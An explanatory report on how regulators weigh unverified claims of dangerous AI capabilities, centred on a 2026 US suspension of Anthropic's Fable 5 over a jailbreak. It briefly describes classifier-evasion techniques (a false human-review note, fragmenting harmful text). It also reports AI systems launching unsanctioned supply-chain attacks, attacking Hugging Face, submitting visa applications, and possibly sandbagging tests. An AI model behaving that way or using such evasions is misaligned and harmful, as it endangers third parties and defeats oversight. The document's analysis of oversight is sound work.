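# How regulators respond to unverified reports of dangerous AI capabilities and safety failures

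## What an unverified danger is and who can act on it

An unverified report is a claim, not confirmed by anyone independent of the claimant and the developer, that an AI model can do something dangerous or that something has already gone wrong with one. The claimant might be an employee, a rival firm, a security researcher or an intelligence agency. A regulator can ignore the claim, ask questions or restrict the model, and has to choose before knowing whether the claim is true. Governments now face this choice. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

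### Frontier models and how people test them

Frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models, are among the most capable AI models built so far. The developer is the company that trains a model and decides how to release it. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights ("open weights") and can no longer control who uses the model or how.

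A model's abilities come from training rather than being programmed line by line, so the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do. The developer also adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, or install a filter (a classifier) that checks inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous content. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

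Some tests are exams, such as DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with US government testers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models generally got half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. They mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as risky. Scale keeps the questions secret because a model that was trained on them could score well without having the skill.

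Exams are less useful for testing agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. Testers instead watch agents work in a simulated environment. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services that other systems depend on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Testers need to check an agent's actions as well as the end result. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who looks only for the correct booking can miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way.

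A third job is to attack the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers attacked the company's classifiers. In one attack, they added a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and the classifier missed the harmful content entirely. In another, they split a harmful text into fragments that each looked harmless.

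### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures show only that it did not do it for those testers, with the prompts, tools and computing time they used. Researchers call the attempt to draw out everything a model can do "capability elicitation". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target as the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, through better prompting, further training or more computation per answer.

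A little notation makes the problem plain. Let $s(e)$ be the model's score under elicitation method $e$, let $E$ be the methods the testers tried, and let $A$ be all the methods open to an attacker. If attackers can do everything the testers did, then

$$\max_{e \in E} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in A} s(e).$$

The developer reports the left side, but the regulator wants to know the right side. This is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI for offensive cyber operations, treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound. The gap can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 finding by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that changing the elicitation shifted results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. Elicitation also has no natural stopping point, since some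 further trick will always raise the score, and the Google DeepMind paper leaves open how much effort is enough. A model may also strategically underperform on the test.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. Testers often work on a version without safeguards, which ordinary users don't have. Such a test shows what the model could do if someone stole the weights or found a good enough jailbreak, not what ordinary users can currently get from it. News of a "dangerous" model often leaves out which of these the testers measured.

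*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concedes that the elicitation gap is the best argument for limiting access to a model, since nobody can establish an upper limit on what others will get it to do. That seems right, but the argument applies to every capable model all the time. It gives a regulator a reason to be wary in general, but the regulator needs a specific report to know which model to worry about at a given time.

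### Two kinds of report

Some reports claim that a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a nerve agent, or to break into a bank. Because the claim is about the model itself, anyone with the right access can rerun the test.

Other reports concern a past safety failure that the developer has not disclosed. Rerunning the model does very little to verify such a report. Investigators need a record of what the model did, when staff noticed, and whom they told. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model under test had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May. The department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The delay of up to five months does not by itself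 establish concealment, because the company may have discovered the applications late, and an outsider cannot tell from the dates whether it did.

One event can lead to reports of both a dangerous capability and a safety failure. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was a failure of control and also evidence of what the models could do.

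### Four states of evidence

A report of either kind can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Take an invented developer, Northmoor, and its invented model, Heron.

- Rumour: nobody with first-hand knowledge stands behind the claim and it contains nothing to check. An anonymous post asserts that Heron can design a nerve agent, with no transcript and no prompt.
- Credible but unconfirmed: the source is in a position to know, or the material is specific enough to check, but no independent party has checked it. A Northmoor engineer hands a regulator a dated internal summary in which Heron, without safeguards, produced a synthesis route. Northmoor calls the summary an early draft.
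- Independently confirmed: someone with no stake in the answer has reproduced the result, or has read the records of the event. A government laboratory runs the engineer's prompts, and its chemists judge the route workable.
- Disputed after testing: competent people have looked and still disagree. The government laboratory gets a route in 4 of 50 attempts, a university team gets none in 200, and the team adds that the laboratory's chemists forgave a missing step.

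The first two are unverified in the strict sense. The standard of proof determines how far a regulator may act on each.

In the disputed case, the two teams almost certainly got different results because they used different methods or graded differently, not because of luck. If Heron's true success rate were 8% under a method both teams shared, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent attempts would be $0.92^{200}$, which is less than one in ten million. The useful next step is to compare the teams' set-ups. If the laboratory's four successes are sound, the university's 200 failures do not refute them. Chemists need to judge whether those successes are sound, because more runs of the model will not settle that question.

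### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

The developer holds nearly everything that could move a report from the second state to the third. With the weights, a tester can remove the safeguards and see what the model can do without them. Logs record what the model did in a given incident and whether any customer has already used a jailbreak. Internal test results show what the developer found and how thoroughly it looked. An outsider with a paid account has none of this, and can discover a jailbreak but has little way to tell whether anyone else has used it or how much the unprotected model could add.

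The material Anthropic gave government testers to help them succeed shows what other outsiders lack. It voluntarily provided versions of its models without any protection, direct access to classifier scores, details of how the safeguards fit together, and a record of known vulnerabilities. The company said testers would be searching blindly without such material. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation, but they can limit an evaluator's access or dispense with the evaluation, according to the Associated Press. Companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Such an auditor will see more than the public does, but its independence is harder to judge when the developer is the client.

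Government testers have an advantage too, because they have national security information that frontier developers lack, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out. A developer may know exactly what its model wrote about a pathogen without knowing whether that included the difficult part.

The party that knows the most about a reported danger usually also has the most to lose from confirming it. But a regulator who discounts everything the developer says ignores most of the available evidence.

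Time pressure makes this worse. Nobody can recall published or stolen weights, and further training easily removes their safeguards. A working jailbreak can spread as fast as people can copy text. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to US lawmakers in October 2026 would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Careful testing is much slower. The AI Security Institute estimated that building its early test suites took thousands of hours of staff time. So the decision may well come before the test that would settle the matter is finished. The pressure is weaker when a failure is over and the developer has fixed its cause, because spending a few weeks reading logs may then do little harm.

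A regulator deciding whether to act on an unverified report can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention against a danger that does not exist, which deprives users of a service and the developer of income for no benefit. A missed danger is a failure to intervene against a real one. With the same evidence, a regulator can make one error less often only by making the other more often. Missed dangers tend to become apparent eventually, but a false alarm may never be discovered, because that would require showing that the model lacks a capability. A regulator that suspended a harmless model can therefore go on believing that it prevented harm.

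### The authorities

Five authorities, or groups of them, matter most.

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose AI models and can investigate, order corrections and fine.
- The US Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers.
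- State attorneys general enforce the laws of their own states and can ask a court for an injunction, the route that Florida has taken against OpenAI.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests models and advises the government, but cannot order a developer to do anything.

On paper, the AI Office has the fullest set of powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* adds that these powers apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers.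 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

In the United States, the people who test AI models are separate from those who can give orders. CAISI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that year CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence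 (CAISSI), though most of its record is under the old name. The office is very small for a government that must judge a report within days. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press found that by late 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

The FTC approached frontier AI as a consumer protection regulator. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026).

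The British institute has the larger budget but cannot compel companies to cooperate. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in *Safety first?* that voluntary testing did not provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for statutory powers.

A newer American body may yet change this. On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, "super intelligence" being his administration's term for AI. Within a week, after the visa disclosure, the force declared that AI companies must report and remedy security incidents, but it named no penalty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) was the first to report the declaration. On 17 October the force's head, Jay Clayton, spoke about incident reporting again, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described the force as still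 considering mandatory reporting.

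## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic had introduced an earlier Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could do serious damage if misused. Selected companies got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was the public version, with much heavier safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) explains that Anthropic routed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

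### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story, reported people close to the matter as saying that, days before the release, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. Any such approval had no legal force. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary reviews before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

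By Thursday 11 June, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the company told Anthropic first. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, and added that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him, not just Anthropic's. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

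Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon had good reason to want Fable 5 on sale, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a competitor. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name them or describe what they had found.

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other senior officials. A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". An Anthropic source said the government phoned the company at about 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic's chief executive,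 Dario Amodei, joined three calls with roughly half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic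 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what evidence he based this on.

The 90-minute deadline probably came with the 1 p.m. call, although reports often attribute it to the letter. According to the most detailed account, the deadline was given in the call and expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

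The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. The model, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was offline by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed available.

### Did Anthropic refuse to cooperate?

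David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a serious bypass, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks added that the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale once Anthropic had fixed the problem. His account was second-hand, as he said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. A senior White House official gave Politico much the same story, calling the export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging.

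A person close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials had never begged or even asked, and had only announced a deadline. In both versions, officials wanted Fable 5 offline before they sent the letter, and Amodei did not agree to it. The versions differ on whether officials offered to work with the company on a repair and whether they told it enough to act on. Nearly all the people describing the calls are anonymous, and each speaks for one side, so the dispute cannot be settled from the press accounts.

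Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports another complaint from officials, that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. It is hard to see how, since the order was voluntary and Anthropic had given the government access before launch.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government's best argument rests on Anthropic's own statements. The company had said for months that Mythos-level hacking skill was too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 had that skill beneath its safeguards. If a user could get past the safeguards at one point, officials could not know on 12 June how much further that user could go. They had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he was reluctant to take Fable 5 offline over a known weakness.

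Anthropic denied that the weakness exposed anything of the kind. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the flaws that the model had found as few, minor and already known. Government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over a single one would stop all new releases.

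On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added a comparison with other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The eight models it listed as tested on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could all produce the same demonstration.

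The company made this comparison itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. The post doesn't include success rates or the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the weaker models succeeded.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, came closest to providing an outside check. Anthropic showed her the research paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged the behaviour to be ordinary defensive work that should never have led to an export control. She also says the researchers tried Opus and Mythos alongside Fable 5, but she doesn't give separate results for each model. She reviewed the paper but did not rerun the tests. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had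 spoken with technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). His comment supports Anthropic's claim, but it isn't based on a new test either.

Amazon's spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The company did not confirm that it had tested the model for jailbreaks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The government has not published the NSA's view of the findings either. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that, six days after the order, the government had offered no official explanation.

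The public evidence favors Anthropic's description of Amazon's findings. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated within days of the launch, so it can't rule out that someone could have used the same opening to reach something worse. Officials who feared this were not irrational, but they have produced no evidence that anyone did it.

### Other possible motives

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to a person familiar with the matter, the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said officials had not raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak.

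Herrera and Nolan recount a related Washington Post story. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

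If that is right, Amazon's report gave the government an opportunity to do something that part of it already wanted. A fear of foreign access would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The jailbreak concerned only Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners.

Critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, which made the denial less convincing. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable cyber capabilities.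 An administration official told Axios this was because other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and said any that reached it would have to go through the administration.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. They first met officials in person on Monday 15 June, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026), and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts regard as impossible with current methods. Later that month Amodei stepped back to reduce the friction, and co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick.

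The government made its first concession on Friday 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an approved list and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed under the original restrictions and was unavailable for a few more days. That makes sense only if the government cared more about who the users were than about the safeguards.

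On 30 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models in another letter, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and kept negotiating over access for its other partners.

The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocked that technique over 99% of the time. The classifier fell far short of a safeguard that nobody could bypass, and the figure is little evidence of how well it works against other techniques. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour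 would make the model less useful to defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right.

Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own comparison, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If that comparison is sound, the fix did little to limit what an attacker could do. The fix would still have been useful if someone could have extended the technique to draw out abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

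According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is slightly awkward for the government because it includes the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick signed the order. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Anthropic also made four commitments:

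- It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
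- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The post mentions no penalty for breaking any of the commitments. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had said, without elaborating, that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Because the company was preparing to list its shares, the possibility of a second order may have been a stronger incentive than any written term.

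### Reactions to the order

Security specialists objected first, mostly on practical grounds. Stamos organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, that called on the administration to reverse the order. The signatories argued that defenders need models that can find flaws, that foreign developers would keep building them, and that American companies might now remove that ability for fear of punishment. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued these models but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris, a signatory who had read the paper, said her colleagues had not yet read it.

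Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticised the use of an export control. She told the Financial Times that it shut out allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model to strengthen their own defences. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said it was assessing the consequences for EU citizens.

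Many people who favour government powers over frontier AI disliked how the administration had used them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for regulation, warned against impulsive decisions and political favouritism, Japan Today reported. Anthropic also favoured such powers. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay arguing that government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment had found unacceptably dangerous. As far as anyone outside government could tell, the order was issued without such an assessment.

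Supporters of the order included Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. Critics including Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused such supporters of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely opposed AI regulation under President Biden. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't help establish whether the danger was real.

Other developers adjusted quickly. By 26 June OpenAI had agreed, at the administration's request, to release its new model GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

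### The questions from Congress

On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the order was based on, who had carried them out, and whether other public models had the same capability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted and who would decide. They requested a response by 26 June.

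Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through an interagency review. Kessler said none was required, because an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was CAISI's job.

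Kessler's reported answers do not show when CAISI assessed Fable 5. It may have done so before launch, when by several accounts the government raised no objection, or on 11 or 12 June, when it had Amazon's findings. Only an assessment in June could have confirmed the report that led to the order.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement, and her colleague Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler did not accept that more regulation would mean more security. He added that companies now knew the bureau could limit their models if they stayed out of the voluntary process.

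In an August letter reported by CyberScoop, five Democratic senators complained to the administration that it had overstepped with Fable 5 and had been too passive when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

### What else the government could have done on 12 June

The House members also asked whether officials had invited Anthropic to pause, restrict or repair the model before ordering it to do so. Officials had several milder options that day. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that a functioning administration would simply have requested more testing or more safeguards before release. The later settlement suggests other options.

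| Step | Known attempts before the letter | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily | Officials say they asked for hours; people close to Anthropic describe only a 90-minute demand | The order made the question moot |
| Give Anthropic the evidence and time to answer it | Amazon had shared its findings; Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence; Amodei asked for more time | The two sides reviewed the report together for two weeks |
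| Have CAISI test the finding on Fable 5 and on weaker models | Officials consulted the NSA; no known CAISI test of the finding | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards |
| Add a safeguard while Fable 5 stays online | Sacks says officials asked for a fix; no known offer of enough time to build one | Anthropic trained the new classifier while Fable 5 was offline |
| Limit Fable 5 to vetted organisations | None known | Lutnick allowed this for Mythos 5 on 26 June |
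| Restrict Fable 5 and leave Mythos 5 with its partners | None known | Mythos 5 returned first, to a list of approved organisations |
| Exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees | None known | Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June |

Some of these options would not have satisfied an official who believed the worst. Leaving Fable 5 online during the repair could have meant more than two weeks of exposure, which would have been reckless if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos-level hacking. Exempting Anthropic's employees would have carried much less risk and let the company's foreign researchers work on the repair.

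The government's most serious omission appears to be not testing the finding on weaker models. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same flaws, so a first comparison took a few days at most. Government testers could have run their own comparison over the weekend, with Fable 5 offline if necessary, and would have known by Monday whether the company's main defence was true.

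## When a report is credible enough to act on

After Amazon's chief executive described a jailbreak of Fable 5 to the Treasury Secretary, officials had to decide how far to trust the report. The law usually breaks such a decision into steps, each with its own standard of proof, so a regulator can ask questions on limited evidence but needs much more to impose a lasting restriction.

### From suspicion to a finding

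"Reason to suspect" is the lowest of the common standards. It requires the regulator to point to some fact that makes the danger a real possibility, even if an innocent explanation is at least as likely. "Reasonable grounds", often called "reason to believe" in American statutes, requires specific facts that would lead a sensible outsider to think the claim is true, although nobody has yet heard the developer's full answer. A substantiated finding comes after someone has weighed the evidence on both sides.

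In the invented case of Northmoor and its model Heron, the engineer's dated summary of a synthesis route gives a regulator reason to suspect. If Northmoor's logs contain the same output and the prompts that led to it, the regulator has reasonable grounds. The regulator cannot make a finding until chemists have assessed the route and Northmoor has had a chance to dispute their assessment.

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a warning called a qualified alert. The panel was appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online text, lets the panel send an alert when it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The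 panel must give the relevant facts and its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which suggests investigation rather than punishment.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the expert panel to issue an alert, or 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, because an alert could have serious consequences for the developer. Only a third of the members need to support a request that the Commission demand information from a developer. The experts must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests. They can also withdraw or correct an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rules.

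A majority vote protects developers from a careless alert, but it may be slow when a jailbreak is spreading. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for an alert. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, reports that the panel has since contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. It mentions no qualified alert.

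The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model. Under *Article 93*, in the Commission's consolidated text, that evaluation must have led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

The same article allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but sets no standard of proof for these measures, the harshest available, beyond the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission could seek a recall on weaker evidence than it needs to ask for a better filter. It would be strange if a court accepted that reading, since a recall is much harder to justify as necessary, but the higher standard comes from the word "necessary" rather than from an explicit rule about evidence.

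American consumer protection law also distinguishes between demanding information from a company and ordering it to change its conduct. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, testimony and written answers during an investigation (FTC, 2025). To issue a complaint, it needs "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law. If it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, it can also ask a federal court to stop the conduct while the case proceeds. When a company contests a complaint, the agency can impose a final order only after a trial-type hearing, and the company can appeal to the courts.

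"Reason to believe" still requires some evidence. In *Hunt Foods and Industries, Inc. v. FTC*, the appeals court reasoned that the FTC cannot have reason to believe without facts in its possession, which is why it investigates first. The public interest in a complaint must also be "specific and substantial", as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Klesner* (1929).

A company has little chance of getting a weak complaint thrown out early. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980), an oil company argued that the Federal Trade Commission had issued a complaint against it without any reason to believe it had broken the law. The Court refused to consider that argument until the agency's proceedings had finished. It held that a complaint was not a definitive ruling and that even substantial legal expense did not count as irreparable injury. Even a mild step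 such as a complaint can therefore be expensive for a company that has done nothing wrong.

The FTC needs the same "reason to believe" to request an injunction as to issue a complaint, but a judge must also approve the injunction. No judge had to approve the "is informed" letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department both judged the danger and imposed the restriction, and the order took effect before Anthropic could contest it.

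### Grading the source and the claim

NATO's system for grading intelligence gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Separate grades would suit AI regulators too, because a reliable person can pass on a mistake, and a working jailbreak can come from someone known for seeking attention.

The source's access to information matters most. A customer can show how a model replied to a prompt, but only someone inside the company is likely to know whether other customers have got the same reply. A regulator should also check whether the source's earlier claims held up and what the source stands to gain. It should give somewhat less weight to a rival's warning and more to a warning that could hurt the person giving it. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had little to gain from the suspension.

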